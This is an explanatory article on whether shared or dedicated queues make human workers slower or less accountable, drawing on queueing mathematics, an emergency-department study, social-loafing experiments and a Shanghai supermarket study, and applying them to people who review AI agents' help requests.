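# Shared queues and reduced accountability: when pooling work slows human workers, and what it means for people who answer AI agents' help requests

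## What queueing theory predicts when lines are combined

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. At some steps it sends a person a question or a request for approval and waits for the answer before continuing. This message is called a help request, and the person who answers it is an overseer, or reviewer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around such agents, describes one route for these requests. When an agent encounters uncertainty or an unclear instruction, it passes its request to an orchestrator, the component that coordinates the agents' work. The orchestrator then decides whether to escalate the request to a human.

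An organisation that runs many AI agents needs several overseers to answer their requests. The requests can wait in one line shared by all the overseers, or each overseer can have a separate line. The standard prediction of queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is that requests are answered sooner with a shared line, assuming that people work at the same pace under either arrangement. Studies of an emergency department, a supermarket and laboratory tasks have found that people can work more slowly when the line is shared, though the researchers disagree about the cause. Whether people also work less carefully is a separate question, and it matters more for the oversight of AI agents. None of these studies observed people answering AI agents, so applying their findings to overseers is an inference.

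### The terms

A *server* is the person who handles the waiting work, such as a physician, a cashier, a call-centre agent or a reviewer. The *arrival rate* is the average number of items that arrive per hour. The *service time* is the time a server spends working on one item, not including the time the item waits. *Load* is the share of their time that servers must work to keep up with arrivals. A reviewer who receives 4.8 requests an hour and spends ten minutes on each must work 48 minutes in every hour, so the load is 80%. If the load is 100% or more, the line grows without end unless some of the waiting items drop out.

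A *pooled queue* is one shared line for several servers. A *dedicated queue* holds items already assigned to one particular server. Cao, He and colleagues note in *To Pool or Not to Pool* (2020) that call centres and outpatient clinics mostly use pooled queues, while supermarkets and immigration checkpoints mostly use dedicated ones.

*First-free routing* gives the next item to whichever server finishes first, so a slower server gets fewer items. *Round-robin assignment* gives items to the servers in a fixed order, regardless of each server's speed or workload. The formulas for a pooled queue below assume first-free routing.

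### Why a shared line shortens the wait

Separate lines waste capacity because one server can sit idle while items wait for another. Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, gave an example from telephone engineering. If ten trunk lines form one group and eight form another, a call can fail in one group while trunks stand idle in the other, so a single group of eighteen should lose fewer calls. Engineers had long taken this for granted, but Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021), in *Pooled vs. Dedicated Queues when Customers Are Delay-Sensitive*, credit Smith and Whitt with the first mathematical investigation of it.

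Suppose two reviewers average ten minutes per request and carry a load of 80%. The textbook model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another (a Poisson process), and that service times follow an exponential distribution, in which many requests are short and a few are very long. For separate lines, the model also assumes that each arrival picks a line at random and cannot switch afterwards, as Third Bit's *Pooled vs. Separate Queues* (2026) explains.

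With separate lines, a request then takes an average of the service time divided by one minus the load, which is 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 minutes, including 40 minutes of waiting. With a shared line, the reviewers work just as hard, but the load is squared in the formula, so the average falls to 10/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 27.8 minutes, including 17.8 minutes of waiting.

The same model shows where the 22 minutes come from. With separate lines, each reviewer is idle 20% of the time and has at least one request waiting behind the current one 64% of the time. Since the two lines run independently, one reviewer is idle while a request waits for the other about 26% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.64). This never happens with a shared line. Sharing the line reduces the chance that a request has to wait only slightly, from 80% to 71%, but it halves the average wait for those that do, from 50 minutes to 25, because two people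 now work through the same line.

*To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* (van Dijk and van der Sluis, 2008) gives the pooled wait as r/(1 + r) times the separate wait at any load r. Since r is below one, pooling two such servers always cuts the wait by more than half. Third Bit adds that the advantage grows with load. This holds for total time, including service, where separate lines take 1 + r times as long as a shared one. For waiting alone, the ratio of separate to pooled time falls towards two as load rises, though the number of minutes saved keeps growing.

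Besanson (2026) applies this model to AI agents in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for enforcing rules on agents while they run, and treats the human operators who receive escalations as one pooled queue. The expected wait is the probability of having to wait, divided by the difference between the number of escalations all the operators together can handle per hour and the number that arrive per hour. For the two reviewers, that is 0.71/(12 − 9.6) hours, the same 17.8 minutes. Besanson points out that the escalation threshold determines the arrival rate, so it has to be chosen with staffing in mind. The wait also has to fit within the period in which the agent's action can still be undone. If no operator can answer in that time, the system should treat the action as denied.

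Besanson's worked case is a purchase order of €50,000 or more, with a limit of ten minutes. At 80% load, about 65% of requests would wait longer than that before anyone opened them if the two reviewers had separate lines, and about 48% if they shared one. Pooling helps in this case, but it would not make up for understaffing. In Besanson's model, operators always work at a fixed rate.

### Limits that have nothing to do with effort

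The comparison above somewhat overstates the advantage of a shared line, because it assumes that arrivals are split between separate lines without regard to the state of each line. A dispatcher who looks at the lines before choosing one avoids most of the extra delay. *Comparison of Policies for Routing Customers to Parallel Queueing Systems* (1987) studied two groups of servers, each with its own line, where customers could not switch lines. The best possible routing would give delays almost identical to those of a combined system, and simply sending each arrival where the expected delay was shortest came close to the best routing in every simulated case.

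Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for large systems. They simulated 100 servers facing 20% more work than they could handle, with customers who gave up if they waited too long. With one shared line, 16.7% of customers gave up. With dedicated lines, and each arrival sent to the shortest, 17.2% did, so the extra idleness made little difference. About half of the customers on dedicated lines began service at once, compared with almost none on the shared line. The others waited about two minutes, compared with an average of 44 seconds on the shared line. An organisation can therefore give each waiting request an owner and keep most of the benefit of pooling, provided that it takes the length of each line into account when assigning requests.

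Combining lines can also lengthen the average wait when some jobs take much longer than others. Van Dijk and van der Sluis give an example with fifty one-minute calls and five ten-minute calls an hour, so that each type brings in the same amount of work, at a load of 83%. If each type has its own server, the short calls wait 2.5 minutes on average and the long ones 25, for an overall average of 4.55 minutes. If both servers take both types from one line, calls of either type wait about 6.15 minutes on average. The long calls wait much less than before, but the short calls, which are 91% of the total, wait longer because they now get stuck behind long ones.

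In this balanced case, pooling is sure to lower the average wait only if the longer type takes no more than about five times as long as the shorter. *Sharing Servers in Non-Markovian Queueing Systems with Delay Objectives* (1988) states more generally that one team can efficiently serve several streams when their service times do not differ too much. Help requests could easily differ more than fivefold, since one may need a yes or no and the next may require reading several hundred lines of code. Van Dijk and van der Sluis also found that simple overflow or threshold rules could beat both strict separation and strict pooling.

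Pooling can also lose its advantage when customers decide whether to join the line. Sunar and colleagues model people who see the length of the line on arrival and leave if the wait is not worth it. When demand is high and the service is worth much more to customers than the time it takes, pooling can lengthen the average time in the system so much that customers as a group are worse off. In some of their numerical cases, the welfare loss exceeded 95%. This result holds only if customers can see the line and nobody controls admission. An orchestrator that filters AI agents' requests before they reach a person controls admission, so this limit probably matters less for agents than for callers or voters.

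### The slowdown that cancels the gain

These predictions assume that pooling does not change service times. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, acknowledges that pooling may be more efficient if machines rather than people do the processing. Decades earlier, *Perspectives on Queues* (Rothkopf and Rech, 1987) argued that combining queues, especially queues of people, may at times be counterproductive, partly because it may lengthen service times and raise costs. The paper also cited customers' reactions, their ability to switch to a faster line when queues are separate, and the lack of any published before-and-after study. Its claim about service times was a conjecture without measurements, but arithmetic shows that even a small increase could matter.

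Let the original service time be the unit of time, and let r be the load with separate lines. An item then spends 1/(1 − r) in the system. Suppose that on the shared line each item takes s units instead of one. The item itself now takes longer, and the load rises from r to rs, because the same arrivals demand more of the servers' time. The time in the system on the shared line becomes s/(1 − r²s²). Pooling stops paying when the two times are equal:

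s/(1 − r²s²) = 1/(1 − r)

Multiplying out gives r²s² + (1 − r)s − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is

s = [√((1 − r)² + 4r²) − (1 − r)] / (2r²)

Wang and Zhou, in *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, prove the same result in terms of speed, with d = 1/s as the server's pace on the shared line relative to the old one. For requests that took ten minutes originally, the formulas give these values:

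| Load with separate lines | Time in system, separate lines | Time in system, shared line at the old pace | Slowdown that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 min | 10.1 min | 10% |
| 40% | 16.7 min | 11.9 min | 25% |
| 60% | 25 min | 15.6 min | 20% |
| 80% | 50 min | 27.8 min | 10% |
| 95% | 200 min | 102.6 min | 2.5% |

At 80% load, one extra minute per request nearly eliminates the benefit of sharing a line. If the two reviewers take eleven minutes per request on the shared line instead of ten, a request spends 48.8 minutes in the system, compared with 50 with separate lines. If they take eleven and a half minutes, it spends 75.

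The break-even slowdown is small at light load because there is little waiting to save. At 10% load with separate lines, a request spends 11.1 minutes in the system, and ten of those are the work itself. Pooling saves one minute, so the gain disappears if reviewers take one minute longer per request. The table counts total time in the system. If only waiting counted, reviewers at 10% load could take more than twice as long on the shared line before the average wait was as long as with separate lines. But total time is the right measure for an agent that stops until its answer comes, because it is idle during both the wait and the review.

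Near full load, the shared line tolerates little slowdown for a different reason. A slower pace raises the load, and at that level even a small rise in load makes waits much longer. At 95% load, a slowdown of 2.5% raises the load to about 97.4%, which pushes the time in the system from 103 minutes back to 200. A slowdown of 5.3% would raise the load to 100%, and the line would grow without limit. Wang and Zhou prove that the shared line tolerates the largest slowdown at a load of exactly 40%.

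A pool of two servers tolerates the least slowdown, because larger pools save more waiting. With a very large team, waiting on the shared line almost vanishes as long as the load stays below 100%, and the break-even slowdown at 80% load rises from 10% towards 25%. For the same team, the break-even is only about 11% at 10% load. At 95% load it is about 5%, because a larger slowdown would create more work than the team has hours to do.

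Slowdowns of this size do occur. Wang and Zhou estimated that service times at a Shanghai supermarket were about 10.7% shorter on dedicated lines. Using that estimate in the formula, they found that sharing a line between two cashiers shortens the total time only at loads between 12.4% and 76.9%. Two reviewers at 80% load would fall just outside that range if they slowed down as much as the cashiers did, but they might not.

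People also tend to speed up when they see a long line, which complicates the calculation. In *Impact of Behavioral Factors on Performance of Multi-Server Queueing Systems*, Do, Shunko and colleagues (2018) model workers who speed up as the workload grows but slow down when several of them share it. They still derive thresholds beyond which parallel lines do better than a single one. Wang and Zhou likewise prove that there is still a break-even point when speed depends on the length of the line.

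### How routing can reward a slower pace

First-free routing may give servers a reason to slow down. Wang and Zhou explain that a server with a dedicated queue has to serve every customer who has joined it. In a shared queue, customers aren't assigned to servers in advance, so a server who works more slowly serves a smaller share of the line. Suppose the shared line never runs empty, and one reviewer takes ten minutes per request while the other takes fifteen. The faster one answers six requests an hour and the slower one four. If both earn the same wage, the faster reviewer does more work for the same money. A large enough bonus per item would reverse the incentive, and servers would hurry to take items before their coworkers did.

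Round-robin assignment removes this reason to work slowly. Each reviewer receives every second request regardless of pace, so slow work only builds up a backlog that nobody else will clear. If servers under round-robin assignment still take longer when the line is shared, a wish to leave more items to colleagues cannot explain it. Wang and Zhou make this point about an emergency department that assigned patients to doctors in rotation and still got them through faster with dedicated queues. They think it more plausible that doctors with dedicated queues felt more ownership of their patients and managed the flow more actively.

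## Ownership: the emergency department that assigned patients at triage

Ownership is a server's sense that particular waiting items are his or hers to look after. Any physician is responsible for a patient once treatment begins, but ownership starts while the patient is still in the waiting room. Hummy Song, who studies health care operations at Wharton, told Knowledge at Wharton that a physician who sees that twelve patients are waiting thinks "They belong to me" and wants to get to them. Another Knowledge at Wharton article describes ownership of customers as part of an organisation's culture, which managers can change by changing how the queues work.

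The best-known evidence that ownership makes people faster comes from one hospital in northern California. In *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013) analysed 231,081 visits to its emergency department between March 2007 and July 2010, during which the department switched from a pooled queue to dedicated queues.

### The change in August 2008

The department had 41 beds, up to nine gurneys in the hallways, and between two and five physicians working at any time. A triage nurse ranked each arriving patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Patients ranked 1 to 3 normally went to the main area, which had about four physicians during the day. Minor cases went to a rapid-care area, which usually had one physician. The hospital paid physicians a flat rate per shift, so they earned nothing extra by drawing out a treatment.

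Before August 2008, most patients bound for the main area returned to the waiting room after triage without an assigned physician. When a bed opened, the nurse gave it to the most urgent patient waiting and only then assigned a physician, in a fixed rotation. The patients in the waiting room therefore formed a pooled queue.

From August 2008, the nurse assigned each patient to a physician at triage. The rotation stayed the same, but each physician now had a separate queue in the waiting room. Each physician also received six beds, two hallway gurneys and two nurses. When physicians logged on to the computer, they now saw their assigned patients who were still in the waiting room as well as those already in beds.

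The nurse kept to the rotation even when one physician had patients waiting and another had an empty bed. One physician remembered the start as "a rocky road" because beds sometimes sat empty this way. Queueing theory predicts this waste when a line is split. Staff made exceptions in emergencies. When one physician received three critical patients in a row, two colleagues came over and took two of them.

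### How much time the change saved

To separate the effect of the new system from other changes in the department over the three years, Song and colleagues compared the main area with the rapid-care area, where physicians still received patients only when an examination room was ready. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in length of stay in the rapid-care area from the change in the main area. The result is the effect of the new system, provided that stays in the two areas would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. They also adjusted for each patient's age and urgency, how busy the department was, the general trend over time and lasting differences between the 40 physicians.

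By this method, stays became 10% shorter, or 32 minutes for an average patient of urgency 3 in the main area. A stay ran from arrival to discharge or, for patients admitted to the hospital, to the physician's request for a ward bed. The working paper multiplies the 32 minutes by about 200 patients to get a saving of 107 patient-hours a day. This is too high, because about a third of the patients went to the rapid-care area, where nothing had changed. For the main area alone, the same arithmetic gives about 73 patient-hours a day.

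The 10% comes from a December 2013 working paper. An earlier version from March, *The Impact of Pooling on Throughput Time in Discretionary Work Settings* (2013), estimated 9%, or 25 minutes. The published article, *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (2015), reports that stays fell by 17%, or 39 minutes, and waits by 9%, or four minutes.

The rise from 10% to 17% probably reflects a change in what the researchers counted as a stay, with the "length of stay" in the 2015 article leaving out time in the waiting room. The December working paper already gave estimates of 17% for treatment time, which starts when the physician begins work on the patient, and 9% for the wait before that. Song's dissertation, *Drivers of Physician Productivity and Performance* (2017), describes the study as one of "wait times and processing times". In her interview, she put the total saving at 40 to 45 minutes, which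 fits the sum of 39 and four minutes.

This matters because the estimate for treatment time depends much more on the comparison group. The table below uses the coefficients from the December working paper, except for the change in the main area, which is the sum of the other two columns. The coefficients are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when they are small, so a value of −17.4 means a fall of 16%.

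| Change after August 2008, roughly in % | Rapid-care area | Main area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a physician | −17.4 | −25.9 | −8.5 |
| Treatment time | +8.7 | −8.7 | −17.4 |
| Total stay | −2.5 | −12.5 | −10.0 |

Half of the 17% comes from slower treatment in the rapid-care area. Song and colleagues noticed this and suggested that managers had neglected that area while they worked on the main one. If so, the main area would not have slowed in the same way without the reform, and the new system cut treatment time there by about 9%. If something slowed treatment throughout the department, such as laboratory delays, 17% is the better estimate. We can't tell from the data which happened.

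The estimate for the whole stay is more robust. Total stays in the rapid-care area did not get longer, because shorter waits made up for the longer treatment. When Song and colleagues compared the main area alone before and after the change, total stays fell by 12%, close to the 10% from the full comparison. The 12% therefore supports the working paper's main result, but not the 17%, which measures something else. The estimated reduction in total stays also remained above 7% when they used only the three months on either side of the change.

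### What else was happening in the department

The rapid-care area was not a very stable comparison group. *Applying Lean*, by Murrell, Offerman and Kauffman, reports that the same department opened an area for minor cases in February 2007, one month before Song's data begin. This was apparently the same rapid-care area, but it was at first open only from 8 am to 2 pm, whereas in Song's study it ran from 7 am to 11 pm. Staff also met every week to look for further improvements to the department's procedures. Song and colleagues report that the two areas had been following parallel trends, and their interviews with staff found no other change that affected only one area. Even so, a new unit that is still extending its hours is a poor guide to what an older one would have done.

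Murrell and colleagues also report that the average stay fell from 4.2 hours to 3.6, or about 14%, after the department opened the area for minor cases and simplified triage. This unadjusted before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than Song's. But the saving was at least as large, and neither change involved assigning waiting patients to particular physicians.

Beds may also have become easier to find. Patients admitted to the hospital stay in an emergency bed until a ward has room for them. This wait averaged 301 minutes before August 2008 and 152 minutes afterwards. With about 19 admissions a day, the shorter wait frees nearly 50 bed-hours daily, about 5% of what 41 beds provide. The hospital itself may have grown, since Murrell and colleagues give it 118 beds and Song and colleagues 162. Song's measure of a stay excludes the wait for a ward, but other patients could still have benefited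 from the freed emergency beds, mostly in the main area. The extra beds would have shortened waits even if physicians had not changed how they worked, but it is less clear that they would have shortened treatment.

Other changes worked against the reform. A trauma patient was in the department during 7% of visits before the reform and 28% afterwards, and stays tended to be slightly longer when one was present. The main area also received a more urgent mix of patients. The model adjusts for both, but the researchers had no access to diagnoses, so they could account for patients' conditions only through a five-point urgency scale and age.

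The new system probably moved patients through the main area faster, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

### How ownership could speed up treatment

The new system changed who was responsible for patients in the waiting room, but most of the time savings came after patients had left it. The two are connected because discharging a patient frees a bed for someone who is waiting. Under the old system, that bed went to the most urgent patient, who was assigned to the next physician in the rotation. With four physicians, the one who had freed the bed got the new patient about one time in four. Under the new system, each physician had their own beds and waiting patients, so discharging a patient made room for another of their own.

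One physician told the researchers about having idle time under the old system but no way to bring patients in from the waiting room. "I wasn't in control so I didn't do much" to speed up turnover, the physician said. Under the new system, the physician made sure that staff finished the tasks current patients needed done before discharge. Song told Knowledge at Wharton that physicians also started calling for test results instead of waiting for them to arrive.

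These accounts suggest that physicians saved time mainly by shortening the gaps in treatment. Each had five or six patients in progress at once, and treatment lasted more than two and a half hours on average. For much of that time, a patient was presumably waiting for a test, a nurse or a decision. Treatment time therefore includes more than the physician's own work, and the study does not show that physicians examined patients more quickly. Someone who answers a help request by reading it and typing a reply has fewer such gaps to shorten, unless the answer depends on other people.

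The 2015 article attributes the improvement to greater ownership "over patients and resources", a conclusion based on interviews and observations. Nobody measured how strongly the physicians felt that patients were theirs. Song spent 86 hours shadowing staff in the summer of 2012, four years after the change, so she saw only the new system. The physicians described the old one from memory, when they already knew that the reform had succeeded.

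It is also hard to know which part of the reform mattered, because assignment at triage came together with dedicated beds, regular nurses and a visible list of waiting patients. The beds alone might have been enough, because they let a physician control when the next patient came in. The list might also have mattered a good deal. Song told Knowledge at Wharton that dedicated queues might make little difference if physicians could not see how many people were waiting for them. *Queue Configurations and Operational Performance* (Song, Armony and Roels, 2024) later used online experiments to study ownership and awareness of queue length.

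In the March 2013 version, Song, Tucker and Murrell examined the pooling of patients separately from the pooling of beds and nurses, and found that each was associated with longer stays. They argued that fast workers are sometimes fast because they tie up several shared resources at once, which slows everyone else. If so, part of the gain came from physicians no longer competing for the same nurses and beds, and that part would not require any feeling of ownership. An organisation that only assigned each waiting item to a named person would be copying one part of what the hospital did.

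### The pool that the new system replaced

The old system was also a poor example of pooling. The large savings that queueing theory predicts depend on sending each patient to the first free physician. In this department, a patient had to wait for a bed and then went to the next physician in the rotation, who might be busy while another was idle. The hospital had introduced the rotation to stop physicians from picking the easier patients, so the 2015 article describes both the old and new systems as having the same "fairness constraint".

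The department therefore gave up less by splitting the line than it would have if whoever was free had been taking the next patient. Waits became shorter even though patients could no longer take any open bed, so the physicians' response seems substantial. But the study covers only one hospital, and it does not show that dedicated queues would beat a pool with first-free routing.

### Whether faster treatment was worse treatment

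Physicians could also have shortened stays by doing less for each patient. Song and colleagues checked the hospital's records for signs of this. Relative to patients in the rapid-care area, patients in the main area did not become less likely to have a laboratory test or an x-ray after the change. They also did not become more likely to be admitted to the hospital, so physicians do not seem to have saved time by passing unfinished cases to the wards. Main-area shifts did not get longer relative to rapid-care shifts.

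The odds that a patient in the main area would die in the department fell by about half. Among all the department's patients, the share who returned within 48 hours went from 2.92% to 2.85%, and the share who returned within seven days went from 6.56% to 6.53%. Neither change in the return rate was statistically significant.

These are weak measures of quality. The records showed only whether a patient had any laboratory test, so a physician who ordered two tests where five were needed would look as thorough as before. The records also didn't show whether the tests were the right ones or whether the physician interpreted them correctly. The return rates were monthly figures for the whole department and weren't adjusted for how ill the patients were. They included the rapid-care patients, whom the reform did not affect, which would make any harm in the main area look smaller.

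Deaths in the department are rare, and counting only those misses patients who die later at home or on a ward. The fall in deaths also has no comparison group, because the rapid-care area had no deaths. In November 2008, the hospital's parent network began a campaign to identify sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and this could have reduced deaths under either system. The analysis of deaths also included trauma patients, whom a separate team treated.

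Song and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine clinical outcomes, and they call for further research on quality. Their results make it unlikely that physicians sped up by skipping tests altogether or by admitting more patients, but a moderate rise in missed diagnoses could have gone undetected.

### Whether the old system encouraged loafing

The December 2013 working paper instead attributed the improvement to a reduction in social loafing, the drop in individual effort when people share work and each person's contribution is hard to identify or seems unneeded. Wang and Zhou reject this explanation because the rotation gave slow physicians as many patients as fast ones. Song and colleagues made a similar point about the rotation to distinguish their case from another emergency department, where Chan had found that physicians delayed discharges to look busier and avoid new patients.

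However, the rotation fixed only each physician's share of the patients, not how many came in from the waiting room before the end of a shift. Physicians received no new patients during their last two hours so that they could finish with the ones they had. Under the old system, anyone still in the waiting room at that cutoff went to another physician. If a physician delayed discharges shortly before the cutoff, beds stayed full and more of the waiting patients were left for the next shift.

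Because four physicians shared the rotation, keeping one bed full until after the cutoff would spare a physician only a quarter of a patient on average. But the reward was not zero, as Wang and Zhou's argument implies. The new system removed it, because waiting patients were already assigned to a particular physician and stayed with him or her.

Song and colleagues tested this idea with discharge rates. If physicians had been slowing down before the cutoff, the new system should have raised discharges most in the two hours just before it. Discharges rose by 0.12 patients an hour in the last two hours of a shift, after the cutoff, and by 0.05 more than that in the two hours before the cutoff. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers took it as evidence of less loafing.

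This evidence is weak. An extra 0.05 patients an hour over two hours comes to about one more discharge every eleven shifts. Most of the increase appeared after the cutoff, when a physician had no new patients left to avoid. Song and colleagues attribute that part to physicians receiving slightly more patients per shift under the new system. If loafing had occurred only in two hours of a nearly ten-hour shift, stays during those hours would have had to fall by much more than 10% to produce the overall average.

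Ownership could explain the same pattern. A physician with several assigned patients in the waiting room has a good reason to clear beds before the shift nears its end, whether or not they ever tried to avoid work. The discharge rates are therefore consistent with both explanations.

Part of the disagreement is about what loafing means. Wang and Zhou define it as slowing down to reduce one's share of the work, and the rotation gave physicians very little opportunity to do that. But people can also make less effort because a shared task does not seem to depend on them, without planning to leave it to someone else. The physician who "didn't do much" to speed up turnover under the old system may have been loafing in this second sense. Alternatively, the physician may have felt no ownership of the waiting patients, or had no way to bring them in.

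## Social loafing: effort that cannot be singled out

*Social loafing* is the drop in effort when people share work. The term comes from *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), in which Latané, Williams and Harkins asked students to clap and shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. In groups of six, each person produced about 40% as much sound as when alone.

Part of that drop occurred because people in a group do not all shout at exactly the same moment and their sound waves partly cancel out. To separate this effect from loafing, the researchers ran a second experiment in which students wore blindfolds and headphones and sometimes shouted alone while believing that others had joined in. Students who thought they were shouting in pairs reached 82% of their solo level, and those who thought they were in a group of six reached 74%. Only their beliefs had changed, so this smaller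 drop measures the loss of effort.

Karau and Williams combined 78 studies of loafing in a 1993 meta-analysis. On average, effort was 0.44 standard deviations lower when people worked collectively, a moderate effect. People loafed less when someone could evaluate their individual work, when the task meant something to them, and when they expected their co-workers to do badly. Most of the studies used laboratory tasks with nobody waiting to be served. They make loafing in a shared queue plausible, but we can't use them to estimate how much it would slow the work.

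### Unseen effort and unneeded effort

Loafing has two causes. The first is low *identifiability*, meaning that nobody can tell one person's contribution from the group's. In two cheering experiments published in 1981, Williams, Harkins and Latané varied whether participants believed that the equipment could measure each person separately. Participants who believed it could always do so cheered as hard in groups as alone, while those who believed it never could made little effort even when alone.

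The second cause is *dispensability*, the belief that the group will do just as well without one's effort. Kerr and Bruun (1983) gave groups a task in which only the best member's score counted. Less able members tried less hard, presumably because they expected someone else's score to count.

An organisation would need a different remedy for each cause. Recording who did what makes effort visible, but workers whose effort is recorded can still believe that a colleague would have taken the next item anyway. A shared queue may encourage workers to believe both that nobody can identify their effort and that others could do without it. In an online doctoral experiment, people working from a shared queue held both beliefs more strongly.

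A shared queue with first-free routing adds a third reason to slow down, because a slower server gets fewer items. Wang and Zhou also call this social loafing, although it can happen even when workers' effort is visible and they feel needed. Their supermarket study measured how much cashiers slowed down in shared queues, whatever the reason.

### Shared and dedicated lanes in a Shanghai supermarket

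Some checkout lanes in the supermarket led to a single till. Others led to two tills, and the next customer went to whichever cashier was free first. Managers had alternated the two types of lane to make better use of the space. Handrails separated the lanes, so customers rarely switched, and the store assigned cashiers to tills at random each shift.

Research assistants watched security video from two days in June 2014 and noted when each customer arrived and left. Two assistants timed the footage from each camera, and a third settled any disagreement. Wang and Zhou matched these times with till records showing what each customer bought, how they paid and which cashier served them. The data cover 4,305 transactions, 1,060 of them in shared queues.

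Service took an average of 80.1 seconds in shared queues, just under 5% longer than the 76.4 seconds in dedicated ones. This comparison understates the slowdown, because shared queues were longer and cashiers worked faster when more people were waiting. An average of 1.62 people were waiting when a transaction began in a shared queue, compared with 1.31 in a dedicated one. On dedicated lanes, service time fell by about 8.4% when the number waiting rose from none to one, by another 6.5% from one to two, and by 4.6% from two to three. Some of this speed-up may have come from customers, who had more time to get their payment ready.

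Wang and Zhou therefore estimated the effect in two ways. With queue length held constant, service took about 10.7% longer in shared queues. When they let queue length vary as it did in the store, the increase was 6.86%, because the pressure of a longer line offset part of the slowdown. When they reran the analysis in seconds, the increases were about ten seconds and six. All the estimates adjust for the customer's shopping, the payment method, the cashier, the till and the hour.

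The estimates are not very precise. Their standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 4% to 17% for the first and 2% to 12% for the second. Both intervals exclude zero, but effects at the lower ends would make little difference to most queues.

Strictly speaking, the 10.7% slowdown is the estimate for transactions that begin with nobody else waiting, because Wang and Zhou's model allows the effect of sharing to change with queue length. The model's other coefficients imply a slowdown of about 8% at the average queue length and 4.5% with three people waiting. The decline in the effect was not statistically significant, and Wang and Zhou concluded that the slowdown did not depend on queue length.

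A long line could increase or reduce loafing. It strengthens the incentive to dawdle, because a cashier who finishes early is certain to get another customer. But it also shows cashiers that everyone's help is needed, which should make them feel less dispensable. The supermarket data are not precise enough to tell which effect is larger.

### Cashiers whose output was on record

The cashiers slowed down even though the till records named the cashier for every transaction and the store paid each cashier a monthly bonus based on the number of transactions. Low identifiability, at least to the employer, is therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown. More likely, the cashiers felt less needed when a colleague could take the next customer, or they did not want the extra work.

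Being identifiable to customers may still have affected how fast cashiers worked. Everyone in a dedicated lane can see which cashier is holding them up, while an impatient customer in a shared lane could blame either of two. Wang and Zhou did not measure what cashiers felt, so they could not separate the effect of being identifiable from that of dispensability.

This suggests that logging who answered each AI agent's request might not be enough to prevent loafing. Answering these requests is very different from scanning groceries, but a log would give an employer much the same information as the supermarket's till records.

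Because of the bonus, a faster cashier in a shared queue serves more customers and earns more, which Wang and Zhou call the competition effect. The 10.7% slowdown is what remained after this effect offset some of the loafing. With a flat salary, the slowdown would probably have been larger.

The study cannot show how much larger, because all the cashiers worked under the same pay scheme. A bonus for each item would not be an obvious remedy for reviewers either, because a reviewer paid by the request could approve everything. The cashiers could not gain much by rushing, because the supermarket had strict accuracy requirements, which they almost always met.

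### Why cashiers are a cleaner test than physicians

The physicians in the California emergency department could shorten stays by managing patient flow better, for example by calling for test results, so shorter stays were not clear evidence of more effort.

Cashiers cannot manage the flow in this way, because they do not choose the order in which customers arrive, and each transaction consists of scanning, weighing and taking payment. Wang and Zhou argue that any extra speed in a dedicated queue must therefore come from less loafing rather than better management of the flow.

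This argument rules out one explanation but leaves others open. A cashier could feel that the people in a dedicated lane were his or her customers and hurry for their sake. That would be ownership in the sense Hummy Song described for physicians, but without any power to manage the flow. Wang and Zhou inferred loafing from pace alone, so their result shows that people can slow down on a simple, fixed task but gives only indirect evidence of why.

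Judges fall between cashiers and physicians, since they have more control over the pace of a case than a cashier has over a transaction. Luskin and Luskin's *Why So Fast, Why So Slow* (1986) examined how long courts took to process cases. According to Wang and Zhou, it argued that giving each judge a separate list of cases makes judges more individually accountable, reduces loafing and gets cases finished sooner. Its estimate of the effect was not statistically significant, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the argument.

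### How the supermarket estimate could be biased

Customers chose their own lines, which would distort the comparison if slow customers preferred shared lanes. Customers seemed to like shared lanes, which move faster than a dedicated lane with the same number of people, and this probably explains why the shared lines were longer. But Wang and Zhou found no significant difference between the two types of lane in the number, kind or total value of items bought.

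The data did not include how quickly customers packed their bags or found their money, but slow customers have no obvious reason to choose shared lanes. Regular customers are the most likely to know that these lanes move faster, and they are presumably quicker at the till. If so, their choices would have made the slowdown look smaller than it was.

Cashier placement is a lesser concern because the store assigned cashiers to lanes at random. With only two days of data, slower cashiers could still have ended up on shared lanes by chance, and some cashiers worked on only one type of lane. Wang and Zhou repeated the analysis with the 2,780 transactions handled by cashiers who had worked on both types. The slowdown was 10.8% with queue length held constant and 7.3% without, almost the same as before.

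How the researchers measured service time could matter more. If a customer had been waiting, the clock started when the previous customer left. On a dedicated lane, the next customer knows which till to go to and may already be unloading the basket. On a shared lane, the next customer has to see which till becomes free and walk to it. Any delay counts as service time, even if the cashier works just as fast. A slower changeover could explain much of the six to ten second gap, and comparing the contents of baskets would not reveal this.

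Another problem is that the model adjusts for differences between tills by giving each its own baseline pace, so only tills that had both dedicated and shared queues allow a direct comparison. Tills on single-till lanes always had a dedicated queue. Tills on two-till lanes had both kinds, because Wang and Zhou counted a two-till lane as dedicated whenever only one of its tills was open. The estimate therefore seems to rest on how fast the same tills ran when the neighbouring till was open and when it was closed.

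Although the layout alternated, this comparison is weaker than an experiment because someone chose when to open or close the second till, perhaps in response to a lull or a change of shift. The model adjusts for the hour and the number of tills open across the store, but something else could have changed on that lane at the same time.

A cashier with an open till next door also has a colleague to chat with, which could bias the result. Wang and Zhou argue that it should not, because dedicated tills also stood in pairs. This is a good answer for a comparison between lanes, but not for a comparison of the same till with and without a neighbour.

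### The simulated checkout

A controlled experiment can avoid most of these problems, since the researcher assigns workers to each kind of queue and a computer can supply identical customers. Masha Shunko, Julie Niederhoff and Yaroslav Rosokha ran such experiments for *Humans Are Not Machines* (2018), after a pilot study at Purdue University's volleyball games had shown the need for them. In the pilot, they switched the ticket booths between one shared line and several parallel lines. Rosokha explains in Purdue University's *In the Queue* (2016) that the shared line was so long that the sellers could hardly see it, whereas the parallel lines were more visible. If sellers slowed down, either the sharing or the poor view could have been the cause.

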